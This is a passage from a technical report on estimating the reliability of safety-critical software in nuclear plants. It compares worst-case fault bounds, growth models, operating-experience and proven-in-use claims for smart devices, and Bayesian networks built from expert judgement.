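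Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, suggest why fault rates vary so much. A faulty piece of code runs only if the program takes a particular branch at each decision leading to it, so the chance of reaching it is a product of many fractions. Such products tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield checked this against 28 known faults in a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency and found a reasonable match.

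They also cite log-normal fits to seven IBM and Stratus software products, in which σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the fault rate, ranged from about 2.6 to 3.5. At σ = 3.5, about a third of the faults have rates that differ from the median by a factor of more than 33, so a model that assumes all faults have the same rate describes such a program poorly.

### The worst case for N faults

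An assessor who doesn't know the individual rates can still limit their combined effect. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, start from the contribution of one fault, λe^(−λt). If λ is large, testing has almost certainly removed the fault. If λ is tiny, the fault hardly matters even if it remains. The contribution is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. For N initial faults, therefore,

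expected failure rate ≤ N/(et).

For a protection system, t becomes the number of test demands and the result bounds the expected pfd.

With 10 initial faults and 10,000 hours of testing and repair, the worst case is one failure in about 2,700 hours. The Goel-Okumoto formula, with 10 faults that each cause a failure every 1,000 hours, gives one failure in 2.2 million hours. The difference, a factor of about 800, comes entirely from assuming that every fault causes failures often enough for testing to find it.

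The bound keeps the other usual assumptions of a stable operational profile, perfect repairs, and failure regions that do not overlap. If programmers need d failures to diagnose and correct each fault, the bound becomes d times larger. If the spread is assumed to be log-normal, e in the formula becomes about 2.5σ, which lowers the bound by a factor of two or three for the IBM and Stratus products.

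The bound also limits only the average failure rate. A single fault with the worst-case rate has a 37% chance of surviving the tests, in which case the actual failure rate is 1/t, or 2.7 times the bound. Otherwise the fault has been removed and the rate is zero. The formula therefore doesn't give the 95 to 99% confidence that ONR expects.

The formula does not use observed failures, so analysts can apply it before testing begins, but they must estimate N some other way, typically from the number of lines of code. If, for illustration, Sizewell B's 100,000 lines had contained one fault in every 1,000 lines, the bound on the expected pfd after 5,000 test demands would be 1 in 136. If none of those 5,000 tests failed, they would support a pfd of 1 in 1,086 at 99% confidence, without any estimate of N. The formula ignores these successes, which are the best evidence available for a protection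 system.

In the worst case, the failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to testing time, so each tenfold improvement can take ten times as much testing. Reaching a target of one failure in a billion hours could take 368 million hours of testing, or about 42,000 years, for each fault present at the start. Growth models therefore have much the same limit as failure-free testing.

### A trial on control and protection logic

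In *Estimating PLC logic program reliability*, Bishop tested fault-based prediction on a realistic industrial example. The British nuclear industry funded the work. The program ran on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a computer for industrial equipment. It used 36 inputs to control the motors of a mechanical device and to block unsafe movements. The customer's tests found six faults. Further testing of the final version, including about a million random tests, found none.

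Bishop first estimated how many faults remained after about 220,000 tests of an intermediate version. The estimate used coverage, the share of the logic that the tests had exercised. The tests had covered 195 of the 236 combinations in which changing one input would change one output. If the share of faults still hidden equals the share of the logic not covered, about one of the six faults would remain. A curve fitted to the fault data gave an estimate of 0.26 remaining faults, which Bishop interpreted as at least a 74% chance that none remained.

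The lower estimate has weak support because Bishop fitted the curve to the same six faults and assumed that the program had never contained any others. The choice greatly affects prediction. With six initial faults, the worst-case theory gives at least a 41% chance of surviving another 100,000 demands, compared with at least 74% for any number of demands with 0.26.

Bishop also put the six faults back into a simulation of the logic and measured how often each caused a failure under two input profiles. In the uniform profile, each input was equally likely to be on or off. In the balanced profile, Bishop weighted the inputs so that changing one was more likely to change an output. The faults' failure rates ranged from 0.002% to 0.021% of tests under the uniform profile and from 0.8% to 40% under the balanced one.

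After 10,000 uniform tests, with a repair after each failure, the bound for six faults is 2.2 in 10,000. The measured rates give an expected pfd of 1.6 in 10,000, which is within the bound. But if the program is then used under the balanced profile, the six contributions add up to an expected pfd of about 0.74.

Bishop's theory rescales the bound according to how much more often each part of the logic runs in the new profile. The average scale factor, 1,893, would give a bound of 0.42, which is too low. Only the most pessimistic factor, 3,775, gives a high enough bound, 0.83. The reverse change, from testing under the balanced profile to use under the uniform one, lowered the pfd about a hundredfold. Tests that exercise all parts of the logic evenly are therefore a safer basis for a growth prediction when operators are unsure of the real profile.

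The trial supports the mathematics of the bound, but Bishop supplied the correct number of faults for these comparisons. Estimating that number for a new system is harder than calculating the bound from it.

### Too few failures to fit

Protection software should hardly ever fail by the time it reaches its final tests. Chung (2007) notes in *Quantitative Reliability Assessment for Safety Critical System Software* that such software often can't supply the data growth models need because it is frequently one of a kind and rarely fails.

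In *Possibilities and Limitations of Applying Software Reliability Growth Models to Safety-Critical Software*, Kim, Jang and Ha investigated how much data these models need. Working at South Korea's nuclear research institute in 2006, they applied the Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models to a published set of 34 software failures. The models gave results only after 22 failures. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would need about 220,000 test demands to produce 22 failures, nearly five times the 46,050 failure-free tests that would directly support a claim of that pfd.

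After all 34 failures, the Jelinski-Moranda model estimated that the program had started with 34.003 faults. The remaining 0.003 of a fault gave a failure rate of 6.1 in 10 million per hour, about twice the limit of 2.8 in 10 million that Kim and colleagues had calculated for a nuclear system. They still saw the result as a sign that growth models might be able to demonstrate high reliability. An estimate of 34.03 faults would have made the predicted rate ten times higher, and one whole remaining fault would have made it more than 700 times the limit. Kim and colleagues warned that the apparent high reliability might be a coincidence of the calculation, because the estimated number of faults dropped sharply after each long gap between failures.

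Failures from earlier in development can't easily supply the missing data, because most of them come from functional tests, which do not follow the operational profile. Most failures should already have happened by the time testers draw demands from that profile.

Most growth models assume perfect repairs or average out the effects of imperfect ones, so an assessor who doubts the last repair has to go back to failure-free testing.

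American work for nuclear regulation also moved towards direct testing. Brookhaven prepared its *Review of Quantitative Software Reliability Methods* for the NRC in 2010. Its later *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability* describes statistical testing as promising, based on the laboratory's earlier research. According to Daniels and Tudor, the aircraft software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the defect detection rate, because the methods available when it was written did not inspire confidence.

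Korean researchers kept looking for nuclear uses of growth models. *Procedure for Application of Software Reliability Growth Models to NPP PSA* (2009) proposes a way to decide in advance whether a growth model suits a plant's risk analysis. Park and Jang's *A Software Reliability Estimation Method to Nuclear Safety Software* (2014) proposes a method based on a Poisson process with a changing rate. In 2006, though, Kim and colleagues thought that analysts of safety-critical software most often used Bayesian networks, which combine expert opinion with other evidence.

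Growth models remain useful for large programs that fail often enough under realistic conditions, such as operating systems, and for deciding how much more testing is worthwhile. If the trend in Littlewood and Strigini's table continued, doubling the mean time to failure again would take three to four times as much total testing, which may persuade a manager to stop testing or redesign the weakest parts. For protection software, the failure record is more useful as a warning. If realistic tests late in development still produce failures at a steady rate, the system is not ready for a failure-free test campaign, whatever curve analysts fit to the data.

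## Operating experience with existing software and smart devices

Failure-free tests and growth models both use test data. Software sold for years also has a record of use by earlier customers, which may cover far more running time than any test campaign. Nuclear operators want to count such records as evidence of reliability because much of the equipment they now buy contains software that they did not commission and often cannot inspect.

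### Why plants buy software they cannot inspect

A *smart device* is a bought-in instrument or actuator with embedded software that the user can configure but not reprogram. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, a talk on EDF's work in Britain, gives protection relays, variable-speed motor drives and gamma monitors as examples. Smart devices often perform better than the analogue instruments they replace, with greater accuracy, better noise filtering and built-in diagnostics (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014, *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification*). Plants also have less and less choice as conventional sensors become unavailable. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns that a supplier may switch a product from conventional to smart without the customer noticing.

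A smart device can contain more software than its function suggests. One smart sensor that the nuclear industry analysed had 16,000 lines of code for sensing and another 100,000 for communicating over Fieldbus, an industrial network. Operators would like to examine the source code, but manufacturers may refuse. The code is valuable intellectual property, an outside review takes staff time and may expose faults, and nuclear plants buy too few devices to have much influence. Manufacturers that do cooperate often want a non-disclosure agreement first, according to Parkes's 2022 presentation for ONR, *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*.

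If a plant installs the same popular device in several systems, one software fault can affect them all. This risk remains even when thousands of satisfied users make the device look like a safe purchase.

### From operating hours to a bound

Suppose 1,000 copies of a device have each run for five years, a total of 43.8 million hours, without a reported failure. Under the Poisson model, the failure rate is then below 4.6/43.8 million, or about 1 in 9.5 million per hour, at 99% confidence. This figure is relevant to failures that can occur at any time, such as a sensor sending a wrong reading during normal operation.

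For a device that has to act on a demand, the relevant measure is the number of demands it has met, because the millions of hours that the devices spent waiting are almost no evidence of how they respond to one. If each copy met one real demand a year, the record contains only 5,000 demands and supports a pfd of about 1 in 1,086, the same as 5,000 statistical tests.

Both bounds assume that users reported every failure. If users report only a fraction r of failures, both bounds rise by a factor of 1/r, just as they would if a test oracle detected only that fraction. Software updates also reduce the usable record, because only the hours and demands of the version that the plant will install count. The table shows both effects at 99% confidence.

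| Record | Bound on failures per hour | Bound on the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure reported, all devices on the current version | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 1,086 |
| One failure in ten reported | 1 in 950,000 | 1 in 109 |
| 40% of devices on the current version | 1 in 3.8 million | 1 in 435 |
| Both problems together | 1 in 380,000 | 1 in 43 |

The reporting rate may well be lowest for the most dangerous failures. Somebody complains when a relay trips a motor needlessly and stops production, but perhaps nobody notices when it fails to trip during a brief overload. A manufacturer may also know how many devices it has sold but not how many are running and how many are spares.

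Routine maintenance tests add demands to the record, but these are often not very useful as evidence of reliability. If technicians inject the same signal every year, a program in the same state will respond the same way each time, so 5,000 repetitions show little more than one does.

### What makes a record count

The Task Force allows an operating record the same kind of credit as factory or site tests, but does not accept it as evidence that the design is good. The operator has to show that the earlier installations used the same functions, input ranges, data rates, software version and configuration. The record also has to cover malfunctions in other applications and, where relevant, separate full-power operation from shutdown. A function that earlier users never exercised gets no credit. Experience from ordinary industrial use generally gets none unless it meets very strict conditions.

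Even a small difference between the inputs in the operating record and those in the buyer's plant can cause failures. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its critical function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the maintainers know the combination but the buyer may not. Because maintenance sessions seem irrelevant, the maintainers leave them out of the operating record. If the combination occasionally occurs in the buyer's plant, the software fails each time, even though every other input matches the record.

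Ladkin and Littlewood require past and future inputs to have the same distribution. This is stricter than necessary when the operator knows how the two distributions differ, because Bishop and Povyakalo's formula can allow for a different mixture of demands. But the formula needs a count of past demands in each class, which few users of an industrial relay are likely to have kept. It also does not help with a class missing from the record, such as the inputs that start the maintenance mode.

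Poor version control can make a record of operating experience worthless. Guerra and Sheridan compare two instruments whose manufacturers can supply few development documents. The first was developed with discipline, but the documents are lost or the staff have left. Field experience, analysis and testing can fill part of that gap. The second was developed haphazardly, and nobody can say which version produced the good results.

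Reports of digital failures from nuclear plants are also limited as evidence of reliability. According to the Task Force, plants have traditionally recorded and evaluated operating experience only after disturbances and failures. Operators may also not have to tell the regulator about events unrelated to safety, although the same fault could affect safety in another application. A survey of such reports can show what kinds of failure occur, such as the defect shared by all four sequencers at Turkey Point. But a count of failures cannot be turned into a pfd without the number of systems in service and the number of demands they handled correctly. The Task Force therefore wants plants to collect extra data, such as the time of each event and the processor load, if they intend to use the experience for reliability analysis.

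The Task Force holds that even a good operating record cannot by itself justify a safety system, or even a less critical safety-related one.

### The proven-in-use route

IEC 61508 has a formal route for existing equipment, called *proven in use*. IEC 61511, the process industries' version of the standard, calls a similar route *prior use*. *Prior use*, by the engineering users' association EEMUA, explains that with enough verifiable experience from very similar applications, a user need not follow IEC 61508's measures for avoiding systematic faults. The automation company Omron's page *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not* lists requirements that still apply, including the calculation of random hardware failures, the system's behaviour when it detects a fault, and limits on the hardware architecture.

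The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) warns users that the proven-in-use route is very demanding. They need at least a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, records of hours in use and firmware revisions, evidence that the application is clearly comparable, and evidence about the manufacturer's quality management.

The standard's statistical guidance, in Annex D of part 7, is less careful and describes the statistical approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems and compilers. A 2016 talk on Ladkin and Littlewood's work called this badly misleading. It also said that the annex confuses the Bernoulli and Poisson models and had not changed since 1997. A client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system would easily pass the numerical test for SIL 3, which requires 46 million failure-free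 hours at 99% confidence, but Ladkin considers the method nearly infeasible for operating systems.

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an invented example to show how an honest supplier could misjudge a sensor's reliability. A temperature sensor has run for just over 500,000 hours without failing. For continuous operation, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and 460,000 failure-free hours support that at 99% confidence. A new customer's plant has extreme heat and humidity for a few hours every day. Earlier plants had such conditions only in emergencies, after which they shut down and the sensor restarted. The supplier has also had to change some peripheral chips, and the new ones report errors more often in harsh conditions. Four errors at once, repeated three times without a restart, overflow a memory buffer and stop the sensor. In the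 new plant, the sensor fails about every two weeks, some 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

The conditions were within the sensor's specification, and the 2010 edition of the standard requires only "sufficiently similar" use. An assessor could therefore have accepted the record in good faith. The failure also disabled logging, so the supplier could not be sure that the logs of earlier use were complete.

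In the second half of the story, the supplier corrects the software, analyses it thoroughly and collects another half a million failure-free hours in the harsh conditions. A customer now wants the sensor for a SIL 2 function, which needs 3 million hours at 95% confidence. The supplier asks for two or three more years, so the customer goes to a competitor that has followed the standard's development procedures but keeps poorer logs and has not had to demonstrate any failure rate. The standard thus allows a supplier to earn a SIL through good procedures, without the millions of hours needed by a supplier that relies on its operating record.

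Operating experience still has value despite this criticism. The 2016 talk illustrates this with a passenger choosing between two versions of a mine lift's safety software. The old version has worked for fifteen years. The new one was rewritten because the old documentation did not meet IEC 61508, and it has perfect documents, but this would be its first trip. Most people would probably choose the old software, and with good reason if the lift and its use have not changed.

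The standard is being revised. Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reported that Germany's national committee considered the software criteria inappropriate. The standards body IEC (2016) then published a separate specification for reusing software in safety functions. The third edition of part 7 revises Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's standards catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. The 61508 Association expects the new edition of the whole standard in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

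### Experience with an earlier product

Suppliers often want a new product to benefit from the record of an older one. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes such a claim, which Loebl worked on for the NRC from 2008 to 2010. An American company and its partner argued that their software was suitable for new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

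Many years of operation can be weak evidence of reliability. Fifty years at one plant with one demand a year give 50 demands, which support a pfd of only about 1 in 11 at 99% confidence. A hundred such plants would support about 1 in 1,086, but only if they all ran the software version intended for the new reactors and met the same kinds of demand.

The best-known warning is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path, which took one input outside the range seen on Ariane 4. The software on every channel raised an error that nobody had planned for, and the rocket was lost.

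When a supplier changes the software itself, as with simulated hardware, the new version's pfd is at most the old version's pfd plus the chance that the two behave differently. An operating record can put an upper limit on the old version's pfd, but limiting the chance of different behaviour without a full set of new tests requires analysis of the change. In Ladkin's example, the supplier could separate the sensor's unchanged measuring code from the faulty logging code and show that the two did not interfere. If that analysis is right, the old record is still evidence of the measuring code's reliability in conditions like those in which the record was collected.

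The Task Force accepts a similar argument for a common platform, the basic hardware and software on which a vendor builds different systems. The vendor can pool experience from all these systems but has to compare how each one uses the platform's functions. A manufacturer's reputation is much weaker evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, even if all ten of a manufacturer's previous products were good, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the next one is inadequate.

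### How British assessors qualify smart devices

In Britain, a device's operating record is one part of its justification, which combines an assessment of how the manufacturer developed the device with independent checks of the device itself. Assessors examine the development process using Emphasis, a questionnaire based on parts 1 to 3 of IEC 61508. Few manufacturers have followed nuclear standards, so there are usually gaps. ONR accepts that a review of staff CVs might make up for the lack of a formal training programme. More serious gaps require further work, such as better design documents from the manufacturer or additional tests.

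ONR's guide includes an example of how the evidence could increase with the importance of the device, from class 3 (lowest) to class 1.

| Evidence | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development methods suitable for | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Type tests, commissioning tests, maintenance records, data on prior use, manufacturer's track record, analysis of hardware failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
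| Static and dynamic analysis of source code, independent code review, certification | If needed | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical testing, independent functional safety assessment, review of software tools | If needed | If needed | Yes |

The table lists data on prior use for every class, as one of six basic checks in class 3 and one of thirteen in class 1. ONR stresses that the table is only an example and that operators must justify their own choice of measures. Parkes adds that a certificate from an accredited test house may support the case for a less critical device, provided the operator checks the evidence behind it and whether it applies to the intended use.

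The Task Force's recommendations on access to source code depend on the claimed pfd. For a pfd worse than 1 in 100, the operator may not need the code. At 1 in 100, the operator should obtain and analyse it. If the manufacturer refuses, the operator should show that it tried to obtain the code and that no conventional or already justified device is available, and should then carry out statistical testing. Another option is to use different instruments together, each with its own justified worst-case pfd. At 1 in 1,000, the Task Force expects analysis of the source code and circuits, so a good field record cannot replace that analysis.

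### Statistical testing of devices

Statistical testing is practical for many smart devices because their reliability targets are modest and each test is short. Kuball describes tests of relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, which blow coolant gas through a reactor. EDF combined statistical tests with other tests based on realistic plant conditions. The work cost about £50,000 to £70,000 and took around two years, partly because of Covid restrictions. It showed with high confidence that the relays' probability of failure on demand was below 1 in 100.

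In each of the four operating sequences, the testers gave the relay's four protection functions equal weight. Real demands are unlikely to divide so evenly, but even if they all called on the same function, the bound would rise at most fourfold.

EDF tested a new controller for relieving steam generator pressure by randomly varying the pressure transients and comparing the device with both a model and the obsolete controller. The tests exposed a wrong setting, which the engineers had chosen without full information about the device's control algorithm. After they corrected the setting, the device passed every test.

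Motor drives for gas circulators needed a different approach because EDF uses them differently from the standard application, and the assessment of their development had found significant gaps. Engineers tested various starts and restarts at different speeds but did not claim that the mixture was representative. The results supported installing the drives but did not provide a probability of failure on demand (pfd).

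The most instructive case is a chain of two devices, a detector that must respond when the strain in a structure changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds, and a unit that then raises the alarm. EDF could not run thousands of tests on the whole chain, so it ran about 3,000 on the alarm unit and more than 3,000 on the detector. If no test fails, 3,000 tests on each device support a pfd of about 1 in 652 for the chain at 99% confidence, well within the target of 1 in 100. The true confidence is less certain because the testers used simplified strain patterns and added faults such as broken wires to about 10% of the detector's tests. The alarm unit also restarted and responded more slowly than expected. EDF accepted this behaviour and added it to the operating instructions, but the pfd bound holds only if such behaviour does not count as a failure.

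In its first set of tests, the detector missed some changes that were only just fast enough to require an alarm. An undocumented feature rounded the time interval in its settings down to the nearest five seconds, so the seven-second interval became five. A steady rise of 10 units a second, for example, would register as a change of 50 units instead of 70. The engineers changed the settings, and the detector passed a new set of tests. Years of failure-free use by customers who had set the interval to 5 or 10 seconds would not have revealed the problem.

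## Bayesian networks built from expert judgement

Tests and operating records show how software behaves, but assessors also learn a great deal about its development, such as how carefully the developers reviewed the requirements. A *Bayesian network* can turn that knowledge into a probability. It is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of probabilities for its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it.

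### A network with three nodes

Suppose development quality affects the number of faults, and the number of faults affects the pfd. Before examining the project, an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that development was good. The assessor's other beliefs, which are illustrative, are as follows.

| | Good development | Poor development |
|---|---|---|
| Few faults | 90% | 40% |
| Many faults | 10% | 60% |

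| | Few faults | Many faults |
|---|---|---|
| pfd of 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 30% |
| pfd of 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 70% |

The chance of few faults is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%, so the chance of the lower pfd is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. If an audit then shows that development was good, the chance of the lower pfd rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%.

Evidence can also work backwards along the arrows. Suppose that, instead of an audit, the system passes 1,000 statistical tests. It has a 90.5% chance of doing so if its pfd is 1 in 10,000, and a 36.8% chance if its pfd is 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the lower pfd becomes

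(0.65 × 0.905) / (0.65 × 0.905 + 0.35 × 0.368) = 82%.

The same rule raises the chance of few faults from 70% to 78% and the chance of good development from 60% to 64%.

Leaving out an arrow from quality to pfd is also an assumption, namely that quality has no effect on the pfd once the number of faults is known. This would be wrong if careless developers left larger failure regions as well as more faults.

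The tables can also become unmanageable. If 15 activities, each with three possible ratings, all pointed to one quality node, its table would need over 14 million columns. In *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) completed a working network by asking experts to fill in one large table, for the performance of the design process. They reported that the need for such tables raises difficult questions.

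### How the NRC chose the method

In the NRC's 2011 draft *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems*, Brookhaven compared the available methods for estimating software failure probabilities against ten desirable characteristics, and no method had all ten. Deriving a failure probability from a safety integrity level had only two, because the figures in IEC 61508 were a committee's unvalidated opinion. Another method predicted failure rates from the practices of past projects, but the project data were proprietary, so Brookhaven could not evaluate the method in detail.

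Bayesian networks did better because they considered development quality and represented uncertainty explicitly. However, they did not consider the software's operating conditions, and Brookhaven doubted whether anyone had the expertise to convert development quality into a failure probability. It preferred statistical testing, and planned to use a network only for the prior distribution that the test results would update.

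*Bayes-verkkojen soveltaminen turvallisuuskriittisten ohjelmoitavien automaatiojärjestelmien luotettavuuden arviointiin* (Helminen, 2001), a report for Finland's nuclear regulator, describes four network models for combining evidence about software-based safety systems. *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability* (Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method that uses both direct and indirect evidence to estimate failure probabilities for a PSA. The most detailed published figures come from the network that the Brookhaven team developed with Korean researchers.

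### From ratings to a number of faults

The NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018) applies the network to the loop control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, which Brookhaven also used for its statistical tests, and to a prototype reactor protection system from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute.

The network divides development into five phases, from requirements to installation. Each phase has one node for the quality of development and one for the quality of checking. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so the team listed 125 signs of them, mostly activities from an engineering standard, such as hazard analysis or writing a test plan. Each activity is rated Medium if the developers did everything required, Low if they did not, and High if they did significantly more. The arrows run from the quality nodes to the ratings, so each activity needs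 only a small probability table.

In each phase, the quality of development determines how many faults the developers introduce per *function point*, a measure of software size based on what the program does. The quality of checking determines the chance of finding each fault. Undetected faults pass to the next phase.

Thirteen software specialists reviewed this structure. Seven people from the nuclear industry then estimated the probabilities, though only two completed the whole questionnaire. The team adjusted some of the answers using published averages for the software industry and the fault reports from the two projects. Finally, one person for each system rated its development activities.

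### From faults to a pfd

To convert a number of faults into a pfd, the team needed to know how much a single fault adds to the pfd on average. It collected the records of five groups of digital protection systems in the United States, France, South Korea and elsewhere, which together had met 4,457 demands without a failure. Three-quarters of these demands came from one platform. The team used the records to estimate an average pfd of 5.5 in 10,000 for such systems. The network gave about 5.3 remaining faults for a typical system, with 50 function points and Medium ratings throughout. Dividing the average pfd by this number of faults gives about 1 in 10,000 per fault.

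The team then multiplied this figure, with its uncertainty, by the number of faults in each system.

| | Idaho loop control system | Korean prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Function points | 41 | 56 |
| Average number of remaining faults | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| 5th to 95th percentile of remaining faults | 0 to 23 | 0 to 36 |
| Median pfd | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 53,000 |
| Average pfd | 1 in 1,660 | 1 in 1,050 |
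| 95th percentile of the pfd | 1 in 700 | 1 in 420 |

The average pfd for the Idaho system is 67 times the median because a small chance of a very high pfd dominates the average. A risk analyst who wants the chance of failure on the next demand should use the average. Using the median as a "best estimate" would make the calculated risk 67 times too low, even if every number in the network were right.

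### Do the fault estimates hold up?

For Medium development in the requirements phase, the experts' central estimates of how many faults developers introduce ranged from 0.012 to 4 per function point, a factor of more than 300. Three experts put the chance that good checking would find a fault from an earlier phase at 75% to 85%, while two put it at 30% and 12%. When the team excluded the two most extreme opinions on each question, the estimate for the Idaho system fell from 6.0 remaining faults to 4.3 and its spread narrowed, but the narrower spread is not evidence that the excluded opinions were wrong.

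Project records allow a partial check of the network's estimates. The network implies that about 115 faults were found during development of the Idaho system, but the fault reports list 9. For the Korean prototype, it implies about 124 by the end of testing, but the reports list 33. Developers probably correct many faults without reporting them, so the network is not necessarily wrong by this much. Still, its estimates are about 13 and 4 times the recorded counts, even though the team had already used these reports to adjust the network.

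The software's size is also uncertain. The team estimated the Korean prototype's 56 function points from its lines of code, using an average conversion that could have given anything from 42 to 120. At 120, the average number of remaining faults triples to 30, partly because the software moves into a higher complexity band.

The network also assumes that the ratings within a phase are independent given the underlying quality. Some reviewers pointed out that the activities affect one another, but the team ignored this for simplicity, which makes the network too certain. In the Idaho system's implementation phase, the rater gave nine checking activities Medium and nine Low, and the network put the probability that the quality of checking was Low at 97%. If one general impression influenced all 18 ratings, they amount to far fewer than 18 independent pieces of evidence.

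Experts can share errors in the same way. The team expected that consulting more of them would reduce the uncertainty, but this works only as far as their errors are independent. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n experts is

(variance for one expert) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ = 0.5, seven experts provide only as much information as 1.75 independent ones, and no number of experts can provide more than two independent ones would. People who have worked in the same industry under the same standards may well have correlated errors. The person who rated the Korean prototype had also helped to develop it and had taken part in both earlier rounds of the study.

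### The calibration problem

The step from faults to failure probability is even weaker. One of the two network specialists the team consulted objected that a single multiplier treats all faults as equally likely to cause a failure. In Bishop's trial on control logic, failure rates of faults in the same program differed by a factor of up to 50. The NRC study acknowledges that real failure probabilities depend on the type and location of faults and on the operational profile, and says it assumed proportionality for simplicity.

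The way the team calculated the multiplier also means that the actual number of faults hardly matters. If the experts had doubled all their estimates of how many faults developers introduce, the typical system would have had twice as many faults, each contributing half as much to the pfd. The result for a new system would have stayed almost the same. In effect, the calculation is

pfd of the new system = average pfd in the operating records × (faults in the new system / faults in a typical system).

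Despite its detail, the network gives an average pfd only 9% above the average from the operating records for the Idaho system, and only 72% above it for the Korean prototype. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the operating records. The pfd distribution that the team fitted to them spans a factor of about 2,500 between its 5th and 95th percentiles. The network estimates therefore depend mainly on the operating records of other products, and those products and the demands on them may not resemble the new ones. The team also left the failure of the Turkey Point sequencers out of this calculation, because nobody had counted the demands on such equipment.

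There is also no good set of outcomes for checking the final figures. Brookhaven's 10,000 tests of the Idaho system produced at most one failure. The network's average pfd implies about six failures in that many tests, its median implies fewer than one, and its 95th percentile implies 14. The tests were a weak check on the estimate because almost any plausible result would have been compatible with it.

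Idaho National Laboratory has since tried another way to estimate software failures without much operating data. Its method, described in a report on hazard analysis (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024), combines a Bayesian network with techniques for estimating how often people make mistakes. The estimates of developers' errors may be better supported as a result, but somebody still has to show how often the resulting faults cause failures.

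### What a network is good for

Defenders can reply that assessors have to judge development quality anyway, and that a network makes their judgement explicit. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues make a similar case in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*. They value networks for combining a formal probability model with an easy-to-follow diagram, and for the software tools that let users explore the consequences of their assumptions.

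In Brookhaven's model, raising checking in the installation phase from Medium to High cuts the final number of faults by 65%, whereas raising development quality in the requirements phase changes it by only 0.04%. The second figure is so small because the model's tables assume that each later phase finds between 46% and 70% of the faults that reach it, so only about 1 in 40 of the faults left after the requirements phase survives to the end. In reality, errors in requirements can be among the most dangerous, and a misunderstanding there can get past every later check because the reviewers and testers work from the same document. A critic can identify this assumption and change it, which is much harder when an expert just states that a pfd of 1 in 10,000 seems reasonable.

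A network can also take in test results, as Brookhaven originally planned. If the prior is the distribution fitted to the operating records and a system then passes 10,000 statistical tests, the average pfd falls to about 1 in 41,000. A uniform prior gives 1 in 10,002 after the same tests. The fourfold difference comes entirely from the prior, so anyone who wants to use the lower figure has to defend the fitted prior.

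An analyst can reasonably use a network estimate in a PSA if they also vary it to see whether the plant's calculated risk depends on it. Risk analysts need estimates of this kind. The consultants who reviewed the field for ONR found that analysts lacked guidance on best estimates for software and often used high-confidence figures that made software failures artificially dominate the results. The consultants thought no single method was sufficient and that analysts might have to combine two or more. For a system much like those in the operating records, though, an analyst could use the average from those records directly and get nearly the same answer with far less work.

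A licensing claim needs much stronger support. The network's 95th percentile for the Idaho system's pfd is 1 in 700, which holds only if the network's structure and probability tables are right. Brookhaven's tests of the same system support an upper bound less than half that, at 99% confidence, even if the one doubtful result is counted as a failure. The NRC study describes its results as a demonstration and calls their use in regulatory decisions inappropriate. An assessor who cannot defend a whole network may still be able to defend one or two beliefs about the pfd and assume the worst about everything else.

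## Cautious bounds from limited expert belief

At a minimum, an assessor can state a single belief, such as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 100,000. A plant's risk model needs one figure to multiply, so engineers have sometimes argued that strong confidence in a demanding claim makes a weaker claim, such as a pfd below 1 in 1,000, effectively certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when this argument holds.

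### One claim and one doubt

Suppose an expert believes that the pfd is at most y, but leaves a chance x that it is higher, and can say nothing more. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement. In the worst of them, the pfd is exactly y whenever the claim is true, and the system fails on every demand whenever the claim is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

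The expert can safely put this figure into a risk model, but it is usually disappointing because the doubt x counts as much as the claim y. An expert who is 99% confident in a claim of 1 in 100,000 can support only about 1 in 100. To support 1 in 1,000 with a claim of 1 in 10,000, the expert needs at least 99.91% confidence (x of at most 0.0009). Even an expert who claimed that the software had no faults would need 99.9% confidence to support 1 in 1,000.

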